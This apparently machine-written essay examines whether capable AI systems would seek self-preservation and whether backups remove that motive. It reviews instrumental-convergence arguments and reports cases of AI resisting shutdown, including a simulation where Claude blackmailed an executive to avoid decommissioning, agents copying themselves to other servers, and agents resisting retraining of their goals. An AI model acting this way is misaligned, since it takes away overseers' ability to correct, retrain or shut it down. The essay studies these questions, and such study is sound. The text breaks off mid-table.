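# Whether a capable AI would have a self-preservation goal, and whether backups remove the motive

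## The question and the argument from backups

Writers on AI risk use "self-preservation" for whatever keeps a system running, or able to run again. Many of them expect a capable system to have a motive for it even if nobody programmed one in, because a system that is off cannot do the work its makers built it for. Others think this projects a human fear onto machines. Another reply is that even if a system had such a motive, a reliable backup might remove it, because software can be copied. If a stored copy can start up next week with nothing lost, switching the machine off looks more like sleep than death, and it is not obvious why the system would resist.

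Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, have taken different positions on this question. LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed a survival instinct. He told an audience at New York University, Inverse reported, that AI systems will not care about shutdown because they lack this instinct. Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks repeated in Futurism's *Drive to Survive*, that the most advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. Hinton has focused more on the fact that digital minds can be copied. In the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he calls digital minds immortal because they can survive the destruction of their hardware, and adds that this "may give them a different outlook on life".

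### Goals, weights and instances

Robert Fisher, of the School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh, begins *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* with his vacuum cleaner, which he is fairly confident has no fear of dying. He sees no panic in it, yet it goes back to its recharging station. The machine is too simple to have goals in any serious sense, but it can illustrate two terms. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as a clean floor. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve a final goal. The vacuum cleaner has an instrumental reason to recharge because it can't clean the floor with a flat battery.

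Self-preservation can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, while a smarter vacuum cleaner might value staying in operation only as a means of cleaning the floor. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, including staying in operation, serve a wide range of final goals.

The answer also depends on whether "the system" means a model's weights or an instance. The weights of a neural network are the numbers it acquires in training, and they are stored in a file like any other data. Someone who downloads an open model is downloading its weights. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own context and memory. If two people question the same chatbot at the same moment, they are using two instances that share one set of weights, and neither instance ordinarily has access to the other's conversation. In *Will Digital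 Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes how thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights.

A person has one life to lose, and a widely used model has no close equivalent. Closing a conversation ends one instance, but thousands of others continue and the file of weights does not change.

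### What people mean by shutdown

"Shutdown" therefore covers events that have little in common beyond a stop to some operation.

| Event | What happens | What survives | Does a backup help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The process stops and later continues from its saved state | Everything inside the system | Yes; this is the case closest to sleep |
| Hardware loss | A fire or a fault destroys the machine | Whatever someone had copied elsewhere | Yes, as far as the copy is recent and complete |
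| Retirement with weights stored | The developer withdraws the model and keeps the file | The weights, and perhaps little else | Only if somebody runs the file again |
| Deletion of every copy | The developer, or an attacker, erases the lot | Nothing | No |
| Replacement | Another system takes over the work | Possibly the old system, without its job | Only if the old system gets the work back |
| Retraining | The developer alters the weights | A working system, perhaps with other goals | Only if somebody kept the old weights and runs them |

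The argument from backups works well for a pause or a hardware failure, and it plainly doesn't cover deletion of every copy. It fits retirement, replacement and retraining less well, because a copy may exist and make no difference. Archived weights do nothing unless someone else decides to run them again. After a replacement, how well the old system's goals are served depends on what its successor does. Retraining is an even stranger case, because the system keeps running under the same name and may look unchanged from outside. These events also overlap, since a company that retires a model has often replaced it already.

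These distinctions affect how one reads the evidence. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses a simulation in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to decommission it. He points out that the framing nudged the model to treat decommissioning as an irreversible erasure of everything on record. That is deletion of every copy, or close to it, so the model's behaviour in the simulation is a poor guide to how it would behave before a pause.

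### What a complete backup would contain

If a present-day language-model agent were restarted on the third day of rewriting a company's payroll software, its backup would have to contain a lot for it to carry on as if nothing had happened.

The weights hold the agent's general abilities and whatever dispositions training gave it, but they do not run by themselves. They need code that specifies how the network fits together and converts text into numbers and back. They also need settings, which here include the company's standing instructions, the tools the agent may use and the permissions that go with them. The agent also has stored memory, which consists of notes and files it has written for later use, such as a note that one office calculates overtime differently. Finally, the context of the running task is the text the model is currently working from, such as the latest request, the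 output of the last test and some reasoning about a fault it has partly identified.

A backup of the weights alone omits everything else described above. In ordinary use, the weights of a deployed language model do not change. The model computes each new piece of text from the fixed weights and the preceding text, so whatever the agent has found out since training exists only in its context and its notes. Restoring the weights gives back the model as it was when training ended. It can still write software, but it has no information about the payroll project.

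The restored model may not have the goal either. A goal that came from training is in the weights and returns with them. But this agent's task came from an instruction in its settings or context, so a copy of the weights can bring back the model without the task, unless someone gives the instruction again. Hinton means immortality in this minimal sense, since his only condition in the University of Bristol abstract is that the connection strengths (another name for the weights) remain stored somewhere.

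How bad such a loss is depends on how old and how accurate the copy is. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious, humanlike AI who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a copy five months old. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. If the copy were ten years old, she would come back at twenty-five instead of thirty-five. If it dated from the age of five, Schwitzgebel thinks the event would be much more like death, since the restored child would probably grow into a very different person. Similarly, he thinks small copying errors hardly matter, but with huge ones the result merely resembles Shriya.

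Restoring a language model from its weights is hard to place on this scale. It brings back all the model's skills and character, which restoring a person from a childhood copy would not, but none of the instance's history. Severe amnesia is probably the nearest human comparison.

### Fisher's argument

Fisher's essay contains the most direct statement of the argument from backups for artificial minds in particular. It has no date, but he calls *Ex Machina*, a film of the mid-2010s, recent. He does not set the argument out formally, and its parts are scattered over several pages. In order, they come to this:

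1. An AI's mind can exist in more than one copy. It can clone itself, make backups and download itself to a new body.
2. Its body is replaceable. Fisher gives the mind a high value and the body only a modest one, so that an AI could sacrifice its body knowing that the mind was safe.
3. Engineers can make restoration reliable, even after an accident, as the makers of fail-safe computer systems already do. They would also have good reason to, because a highly capable AI would cost a great deal to develop.
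4. What there is to fear in being off is never being on again.
5. So an AI that is confident of starting up again has nothing to fear from being off.

Fisher puts the conclusion as a question, asking why such an AI would fear death. He does not state the fourth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without something like it, and the argument depends on it more than on any other premise. Fisher accepts that a highly intelligent AI would be aware that it will one day cease to exist, because an AI that makes plans needs a sense of time and could work out the rest with a little physical reasoning. But fear also requires feelings, and he doubts that an AI's feelings would have to include a fear of dying. In humans, that fear is a good evolutionary innovation because it helps people live long enough to reproduce and raise their children, but a machine that can copy itself is under no such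 pressure.

Even if all of that is right, an AI could still have an instrumental reason to stay on, and this reason doesn't depend on feelings. An agent that has to finish a job by Friday will miss the deadline if it is shut down partway through and not restored until Monday, even if the backup is perfect. The argument from backups is strongest against the idea that an AI would fear being shut down, but most writers on AI risk are concerned with an AI that reasons that staying on would help it achieve its goals.

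Fisher qualifies his own conclusion, in some places substantially. He suggests that an AI might instead fear not having a proper backup or not being turned on again. He regards the first worry as a matter for sensible engineering and the second as largely a matter of trust. An AI's confidence that it would be turned on again would depend on what it believed about the people holding the copy, and better storage cannot settle that. Fisher also concedes that no backup lasts for ever, because no amount of redundancy would survive the end of the universe. He finds a calming lesson in this, that an AI that knows it must end some day might decide to preserve itself until a suitable time, and he even proposes giving machines a stronger sense of their own temporariness than people have.

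A more serious qualification concerns endings that the AI does not choose. Fisher thinks that if humans legislated against AIs, an AI might resist "not from fear, but from its sense of rightness", having concluded that it had as much right to exist as humans do. Because this resistance to shutdown would not come from fear, assuring the AI that it would be restored would not obviously prevent it. He expects the danger to be greatest in the early days, when AIs are few and people are afraid of them, and he suggests limiting their capabilities at least until they are widespread and accepted.

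Nor does he want machines that are indifferent to damage. An AI with no self-protection would bump into things, fail to go for repairs and fall victim to reckless or malicious people, all of which wastes money and knowledge. So he wants some self-preservation built in, with limits, and he sketches a rule for it. For an agent *a* considering a decision *d*, the rule adds up three terms:

κ₁φ₁(*a*, *d*) + κ₂φ₂(*a*, *d*) + κ₃φ₃(*a*, *d*)

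Here φ₁ is the decision's effect on the health of all the humans it touches, φ₂ is its effect on their well-being, φ₃ is its effect on the health of the agent's own mind, and the κs are weights set by the designer. Fisher calls the terms costs but asks for actions that do not decrease the total, so the rule makes sense only if the terms measure welfare. Under that reading, a good backup does what he hopes. If the agent's body is destroyed, its mind survives and φ₃ is almost unchanged, so the agent has little to protect at human expense. But deleting every copy would make φ₃ strongly negative, so the rule would weigh deletion against harm to people. Fisher's design therefore includes a self-preservation motive that backups do not remove, and the strength of that motive depends on κ₃.

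He also suggests avoiding individuality altogether. Designers could build an AI as a single individual with many instances, like an ant colony or a beehive. The instances would share their experiences, and losing one would not be threatening.

### Other statements of the argument

The idea predates language models and first appeared in writing about moving human minds into computers. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) describes a robot surgeon that replaces a brain with a program, layer by layer. The program can be copied to tape, and if the machine running it is destroyed, the tape can be used to create "another you minus your experiences since the copy". Moravec thought permanent death would be highly unlikely with enough copies in enough places.

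In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers how such minds, which he calls uploads, would feel about death as well as whether they would survive. He writes that backups would allow them near immortality if they could afford it, and that soldiers with a recent backup "needn't fear death". His reasoning differs from Fisher's. He imagines an upload that could copy itself for a venture that might pay off hugely but will most likely fail, in which case the copy will run out of money and lose its brain and body. He says many people would refuse because they so dislike the prospect of that kind of death. Others would think it not much worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting the evening. He expects the second attitude to prevail, because uploads who hold it will take more such chances and leave more copies.

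On Hanson's account, the same backup leaves one mind terrified and another at ease, and selection among copies makes the terrified ones rarer. It does not follow that a backup gives every rational mind nothing to fear. Hanson also saw that copying creates new fears. If pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves, so he thought some uploads might want skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, destroying the copy inside to keep it from being stolen.

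A related question is how wrong it is to delete copies, which is separate from whether an AI would have a motive to prevent it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage quoted by Exolymph (2016), suggested that if there are ten copies of an AI program, deleting five is at most something like assault. Sonya Mann, who wrote the Exolymph piece, objected that ten conscious copies would be ten minds, each with its own drive to survive, and that going back to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. If she is right, the argument from backups is in trouble because it assumes, as Hanson's partygoers do, that whatever starts up from the copy is the same AI that was switched off.

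### Three claims to keep apart

People on both sides of this dispute tend to conflate several claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The strongest claim is that any sufficiently capable system will necessarily have a self-preservation motive, whatever its final goal. Because this claim covers every possible design, one clear counterexample would refute it. Boudry, in the text that Human Progress published, offers the example of a chess program, which in a loose sense has the goal of checkmate but never resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver mate. A defender can answer that a chess program has no model of its own off switch and so is not capable in the relevant way. The example shows that pursuing a goal is not enough by itself to produce a self-preservation motive, but it leaves open whether a much more capable agent could be equally indifferent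 to being switched off.

A weaker claim is that the systems people actually build are likely to have the motive. This could be true even if a perfectly indifferent superintelligence is possible, because it depends on how developers train their systems and what they use them for. Bengio's remark about experiments bears on this claim. LeCun's remark about evolution does too, but it removes only one source of the motive. Boudry himself accepts that AI systems that escaped human control and replicated in the wild could be expected to resist shutdown.

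The strong version of the claim about backups is that if a system has a self-preservation motive, a reliable copy removes that motive. One can accept or reject this without deciding how common the motive is. In a more modest version, a copy only weakens the motive, by an amount that depends on the kind of shutdown, what the copy contains, and whether the system has reason to expect that anyone will run it. Fisher's question about the confident AI suggests the strong version, but his remarks on trust and on legislation against AIs fit only the modest one.

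## Where a motive to keep running could come from

An AI has no ancestors that had to survive long enough to reproduce, so anyone who expects one to resist shutdown has to explain where the motive would come from. Writers have proposed four origins. The motive might follow from whatever other goals the system has. Training might teach the system to value staying on. The system might imitate the people and fictional robots in the text it learned from. Or competition between systems might eliminate those that lack the motive. More than one of these could apply to the same system, and a backup might weaken a motive with one origin but not a motive with another.

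### Omohundro's chess robot

The idea that the motive follows from other goals is the most influential of the four. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave its best-known statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist its owner's attempts to turn it off.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. To describe how such a system compares outcomes, he borrows the utility function from economics, which assigns each outcome a number. If the system is unsure what an action will lead to, it averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. For example, a chess-playing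 robot can't play while it is off, so its utility function assigns a very low value to any future in which it stays off. Actions that keep it on score higher, so it picks them.

Suppose a chess-playing robot expects to win 1,000 more games over the next year if it keeps running, and none if its owner unplugs it for good. If there is a one in ten chance that the owner will do this tonight, blocking the way to the socket saves the robot an expected 100 wins, so it will do so unless the effort would forfeit more wins than that. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the robot believes the owner will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the owner, and a utility function that counts only chess wins gives murder no negative weight.

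In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that an AI whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

Omohundro allows that some systems could lack the motive because they have what he calls perverse goals, such as turning themselves off, though he considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems. He has in mind systems that can predict the consequences of their actions, and he told his audience in 2008 that he was talking about sufficiently powerful systems, which leaves out an ordinary chess program. In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blogger nevertheless summarises the paper as a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have".

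### Bostrom's thesis and its conditions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues for two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis includes the prediction that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same few means, because those means would help with so many final goals in a wide range of situations. If he is right, one can predict something about a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

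Self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list. He starts with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent could act later to make success more likely if it is still around, which gives it an instrumental reason to try to be around. Bostrom adds that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. He thinks even that agent would care about survival instrumentally "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

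The second hedge allows for agents without the motive, such as one whose goal ends with the answer it is now writing, one that can do nothing more for its goal, or one that can hand the work to something better. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one might destroy itself so that the stronger one could take over. The words "to some degree" mean that the reason may be weak. An agent could have an instrumental reason to keep running and still not act on it, because resisting would hurt its goal more than it helped.

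Bostrom also avoids Omohundro's word "drive", which he finds evocative but misleading because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower sometimes overcomes. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. On this view, an AI's interest in continuing to run would be more like a taxpayer's interest in filing on time than an animal's fear of death, and it would disappear as soon as it stopped serving a purpose.

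The most quoted example is even simpler than the chess robot. In the Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that a robot with the "sole directive" of fetching coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. His slogan for this is that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry finds the slogan memorable but rejects the argument.

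Russell's example shows that even a short-term goal can create the incentive. Fetching coffee takes a few minutes, and the incentive exists as long as a shutdown could come before the robot gets back. But the example relies heavily on fetching coffee being the robot's sole goal. The robot has no other goal that might count against disabling the switch, such as respecting its owner's wish to use it.

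### What Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about copies

Both writers recognized that software is easy to copy. Fisher's essay presents copies as a reason for an AI not to have a self-preservation motive, but Omohundro treats copying as a tactic that results from that motive. In the 2008 paper, he writes that a system that replicates itself ensures that the death of one clone does not destroy it completely, and that sending copies to distant places makes it less vulnerable to a local catastrophe. In the talk, he warned that the chess robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself.

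A robot with no copies of itself has a strong reason to make some, and once it has them, it loses less if one is destroyed. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that if many copies are operating, the loss of any particular one becomes "less catastrophic". But he thinks replicated systems will still usually want to preserve themselves, because each will be more certain of its own commitment to their shared goal than of the others'.

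That reason is rather odd for exact copies, since a robot that trusts itself should also trust a duplicate it made a minute ago. The doubt makes more sense for a copy that has since had different experiences, a copy that somebody may have tampered with, or the proxy agents Omohundro discusses in the same passage, which promote the robot's goal but are not duplicates of it. He is also writing about copies that are already running, which are worth more to the robot than a file in its owner's archive.

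Bostrom argues that preserving one particular implementation or physical object need not be an important instrumental value for software agents, because they can easily switch bodies and create exact duplicates of themselves. It matters more whether something with the agent's present final goals will be acting in the future. An agent is more likely to work for its present goals later if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense even more fundamental than survival as an instrumental motivation. He suggests that people tend to think the opposite because survival is usually one of our final goals.

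He imagines a population of agents that swap memories, download skills and radically alter their own personalities. For some purposes, it might make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Keeping those values would then be a key part of their survival.

Omohundro's examples suggest that an agent of this kind would most prefer to continue unchanged, then to continue with some of its goals, then to be destroyed, and last to continue with its goals reversed. In the 2008 paper he describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist rewrites its utility function so that it loves burning them. Omohundro thinks this could be much worse than death by the agent's original values, since the altered agent would destroy books, while a dead one would only stop collecting them. In 2013 he added that a system facing complete destruction would accept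 a change that kept some of its goals, as a defeated military system might. A backup protects such an agent against destruction, but not against an operator who means to change its goals.

A backup can greatly weaken a motive to keep running that derives from goals, but it doesn't remove it. Bostrom's agent has a reason to be around in the future, which is different from a reason to avoid interruption, and an agent that someone will restore will be around. If the chess robot's owner always plugs it back in after a week, it misses about 19 games by being off instead of 1,000. Preventing a one in ten chance of such a week is therefore worth about two games' effort.

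### Instincts and time limits

Russell argues in Scientific American that a machine's wish to preserve itself is neither innate nor put there by humans, but follows logically from the fact that a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose. The most common objection, which LeCun published in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct, but the argument from goals does not rely on one.

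Omohundro lists "only applies to evolved systems" among the objections he has met over the years. He answers that the drives apply to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees. For example, a committee with unfinished work will often ask for an extension, even though it has no survival instinct.

Boudry's deeper objection is that AI systems may not have the kind of goals that would give them a motive to keep running. In his Human Progress essay he agrees with Bostrom that intelligence is independent of goals, but he takes this to mean that one can imagine an intelligence with no overarching ends, which just sits there and understands things. He argues that all goal-directed behaviour in living creatures ultimately derives from survival and reproduction, so their goals persist from one context to another and they resist interference. He sees no reason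 to expect this of engineered goals. For example, a chess engine's goal covers only one game, or even one move.

He therefore recommends that designers make goals conditional and time-bounded, so that the system pursues its task only while it is running and is always subject to further instructions. Designers might even add a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown in any way.

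Boudry is right that the argument needs a goal that extends beyond the moment of shutdown, and Bostrom states this as a condition. Whether future systems will have such goals depends partly on commercial demand, since companies want agents that can carry out long jobs. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of recent experiments, Chin (2026) observes that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project. He warns that an agent that is too persistent will treat an order to shut down as another obstacle to overcome.

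Boudry's safeguards are also harder to implement than to describe. In the 2008 paper, Omohundro considered built-in time limits and warned that, unless the designer was very careful, the system would have a motive to build helpers without time limits or to use outside agents that had none. His objection holds if the limit applies only to the system's operation and its goal still counts what happens afterwards. The objection is weaker if the limit is part of the goal. A robot whose goal counts only games played before Friday gains nothing from a helper that plays on Saturday, although it could still have a reason to resist a shutdown on Thursday.

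The penalty for resisting shutdown, which reduces the agent's reward to zero, can also fail. It deters the agent only if accepting the shutdown is worth more than zero. Suppose an agent earns its reward only when it completes a job. If it accepts a shutdown halfway through, it gets nothing. If it resists, it gets nothing when the penalty is triggered and the full reward when it isn't.

Boudry's design may still be possible. Russell himself thinks designers can avoid the problem by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. But never having evolved does not by itself make a system that pursues goals over time indifferent to shutdown, so designers or training must produce that indifference.

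### Agents with more than one goal

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that AI systems maximise goals, and objects to a different step. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument from instrumental convergence in three statements:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would increase its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
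2. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So those agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

The first statement considers one goal at a time, but an agent may have many different goals. Preserving itself might serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. A coffee robot that also cares about its owner's wishes has a reason to disable its off switch and a reason to leave it alone, and the first statement doesn't establish which is stronger. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs a premise about whole sets of goals and an account of how the agent balances them.

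Thorstad argues that people who use the argument to show that AI threatens humanity's survival must also show that agents would avoid shutdown in the particular situations where the agents' actions would lead to catastrophe. But a catastrophe would frustrate many final goals, so an agent with those goals would often have a reason to let people stop it. Those making the argument can assume that the agent gives no weight to human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. Thorstad objects that these assumptions are strong and do not follow from Bostrom's thesis. He also cites mathematical results by J. Dmitri Gallow that raise further doubts about the thesis.

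This is a fair criticism of Russell's example, in which the "sole directive" rules out any conflict in advance. It is weaker against Bostrom, because an agent can have an instrumental reason "to some degree" without acting on it. Thorstad does show that having such a reason does not mean the agent will resist shutdown. To connect the two, a defender could argue that developers will often fail to give their systems a strong enough regard for human wishes. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people build AI, and we cannot establish it by reflecting on the nature of goals.

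Backups make Thorstad's objection stronger. If the owner's promise to restart the coffee robot means that a shutdown would only let the coffee go cold, even a modest concern for the owner's wishes would outweigh the robot's reason to resist. The same concern might not be enough if the robot had no prospect of being restored.

### Means that become ends in training

If a system wants to keep running only because that serves another goal, the motive goes away when running no longer serves that goal. If it valued running for its own sake, the motive would be harder to remove. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way training could turn a means into an end without anyone intending it.

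Developers often train a system on a reward function estimated from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of reward learning do not distinguish these cases, so the estimated function tends to reward things that people choose only for their later effects.

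Let *r* be the true reward, which covers only what the person wants for its own sake. Let *V* be the value of a situation, meaning the reward that one can expect from then on, relative to the long-run average, if the agent acts in the best way. The learned reward *r̂* conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. If β were 0, the learned reward would be correct.

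They show how much harm a little conflation can do in a world with only three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. Each time the agent tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward *M* and then returns to the common state.

Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1 per cent. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, because it spends 98 per cent of its time trying to leave the common state. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the learned reward, an agent that keeps travelling to the goal earns about 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state for ever earns 5, so training favours staying. Under the true reward, the agent that stays earns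 −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any fixed degree of conflation, however small, once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. They also prove that a common method of reward learning can produce the most extreme conflation. If people compare single steps by their long-term prospects, but the method assumes they judge only the immediate reward, then with enough data it recovers *V*, up to a constant, instead of *r*. Something similar has happened in practice. In earlier research on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key it needed, and stayed there.

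Marklund and colleagues apply the argument to a quite narrow case of shutdown, in which the human ultimately wants the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then useful, and a reward function that treats means as ends gives some credit for them. The agent can collect this credit only while it is on, so it may keep taking preparatory steps and never finish. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, though strictly the agent values the preparatory steps and stays on to take more of them.

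Suppose the owner of Fisher's vacuum cleaner always prefers to see it charged, because a charged machine can clean. A reward function estimated from those preferences might reward the machine for being charged, and the machine would then stay on its dock with a full battery instead of cleaning. Similarly, if the people who rate an AI agent's work consistently prefer runs in which the agent is still operating at the end, training could teach it to value operating. Evolution seems to have done something similar. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists explain the inborn desires for food and play this way, since both are only indirectly related to reproductive success.

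Marklund and colleagues expect a well-intentioned company to correct the reward if it sees a vacuum cleaner that never leaves its dock, but they also expect another misplaced reward to turn up after each correction. A better reason for caution than the prospect of such corrections is that their first theorem covers only the three-state example. They leave a more general result to future work and think that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation. The mechanism is plausible and can operate in a game, as the ladder example shows, but that example is still far from an AI that values its own operation.

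Chin reports a related suggestion from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests how AI systems respond to shutdown. Training on mathematics and coding problems often rewards little except the correct final answer, so it may also reward getting round obstacles, even when this means ignoring some of the instructions. This would create a general habit of overcoming obstacles, which could lead a system to resist shutdown even if it placed no value on its own existence.

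The effect of a backup depends on what the system has learned. If it values running for its own sake, it loses the time it spends in storage, and a promise of restoration helps only by offering more running time later. That could still be enough to make up for the loss. Marklund and colleagues model an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A week's pause would not lower that average, provided that the agent afterwards resumed with the same opportunities. An agent that gave more weight to the near future would have a reason to avoid losing the week. If the system has learned only a habit of getting past obstacles, a backup may make no difference to what it does.

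### Imitating people and fictional machines

Language models learn from human writing, much of which is about people who do not want to die and some of which is about computers that do not want to be switched off. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry uses this to explain the simulation in which Claude resorted to blackmail. He argues that language models are extremely good at continuing a narrative, so if a scenario reads like a story of corporate intrigue, they will continue it with what schemers say and do in such stories. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text to match, just as it would produce romance in a romance novel.

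Imitation also weakens LeCun and Zador's objection. A language model did not evolve, but the people who wrote its training data did, and their writing often expresses a fear of death. Bostrom discusses a more extreme case, a digital mind created directly from a person's brain, which he thinks might inherit that person's motives. A language model is not a copy of anyone's brain, but it has learned from a vast record of what people want and fear, and it can reproduce that record in detail.

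There is some evidence that stories affect behaviour. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had trained Claude on material about AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and that the rate of blackmail in its test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This fits Boudry's explanation but doesn't confirm it. Because the training combined stories with principles, the overall figure doesn't show how much the stories contributed. New stories could also reduce blackmail even if it originally came from reasoning about goals. Chin himself thinks it came from the pursuit of goals by systems with tools and an awareness of their situation.

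Fictional machines also vary in whether they resist death. Fisher notes that the robot in the film *Bicentennial Man* welcomes death as proof that he has become fully a person. A model that has learned from many such stories could just as easily play a machine that accepts its end as one that fights it, depending on which story the prompt resembles.

Even if a model is only playing a part, Boudry thinks that role-play functionally equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's e-mail and bank accounts. An agent that copies itself to another server because a character in a story would do so has still copied itself. But if Boudry is right that the agent is playing a part, it may have no self-preservation motive in the ordinary sense, and its resistance could disappear when the story changes, even if it has just as much to lose.

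A backup, however reliable, could weaken imitated resistance only if the prompt or the training data mentions it. Nearly everything people have written about their own deaths concerns people who had no backup, so a model has many examples of characters for whom the end is final and far fewer of characters for whom it is like sleep. If the prompt mentions a stored copy, the model may imitate a calmer character.

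### Selection among competing systems

A motive could also arise without any reasoning or storytelling. If AI systems differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their originals, then traits that help a system keep running and spread will become more common. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, believes competition between AI developers is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection.

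Boudry, who co-wrote a paper answering Hendrycks, thinks the domestication of animals is a better comparison. He argues that human designers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and choose the cooperative, friendly and obedient ones, and that with ChatGPT they have even selected for obsequiousness. He accepts that natural selection without human supervision would produce a survival drive. He cites Robotic Park as an example of what to avoid. In this idea from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, millions of robots fight for control of a fenced-off factory, and the winners reproduce. Boudry thinks it more likely that self-replicating AI would escape, which he compares to domestic animals going feral, and he thinks such AI should probably be illegal.

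The comparison with domestication is reassuring only if AI developers select against the motive to keep running, and they may not be doing so. Customers want agents that finish difficult jobs, so the market favours the persistence that Chin describes. A developer who tested only whether an agent was friendly in conversation would not find out whether it would also persist when ordered to shut down.

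In his talk, Omohundro describes another pressure, which favours agents with consistent preferences. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and competitors can exploit such preferences for profit. Markets and evolution therefore tend to remove these inconsistencies, leaving agents that behave more like the utility maximisers in his argument. Selection would then not have to produce a survival instinct, because the remaining agents could work out for themselves that surviving helps them achieve their goals. But a perfectly consistent agent could still rank obedience above everything else, because consistency does not determine what an agent wants.

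When AI systems under selection reproduce by copying, selection favours whatever leads to more running copies. This need not include the survival of any particular instance, and can even favour its sacrifice. Boudry mentions the honeybee, which dies when it stings, as an exception to the rule that organisms try to stay alive. A lineage of AI systems might similarly come to treat single instances as expendable while protecting the servers and passwords it needs to make more. Hanson expected a similar attitude to spread among uploads. An archived backup is not a running copy, so a developer's promise to keep the weights would do little to reduce this selection pressure.

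## How much of the motive a backup removes

Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because it would then play no more chess, but that reason no longer applies if someone will restart it. A backup can remove nearly all of the motive to resist or none of it, depending on the kind of shutdown.

### The loss from a shutdown

The following model is only an illustration and does not come from the published literature. Suppose an agent has a single goal and can put a number on how well that goal will go. Four quantities describe what a shutdown would do to it:

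- *V* is what the agent expects to achieve if people leave it running.
- *p* is the chance that somebody restores it with its goals unchanged.
- *r* is the share of *V* that it could still achieve after the delay.
- *W* is how much of its goal gets achieved if it never returns unchanged, for instance because a successor does part of the work.

The agent's expected loss from the shutdown is then

*L* = *V* − *prV* − (1 − *p*)*W*

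Resistance may fail, and it has drawbacks, including the effort, any punishment, and the harm to anything else the agent cares about. If *s* is the chance that resistance succeeds and *c* measures these drawbacks, resistance is worthwhile when *sL* is greater than *c*. Thorstad's objection about agents with several goals therefore fits into the model as a higher *c*.

Let *V* be 100, *s* be 0.5 and *c* be 1. Four kinds of shutdown then come out like this:

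| Shutdown | *p* | *r* | *W* | Loss *L* | *sL* | Does resistance pay? |
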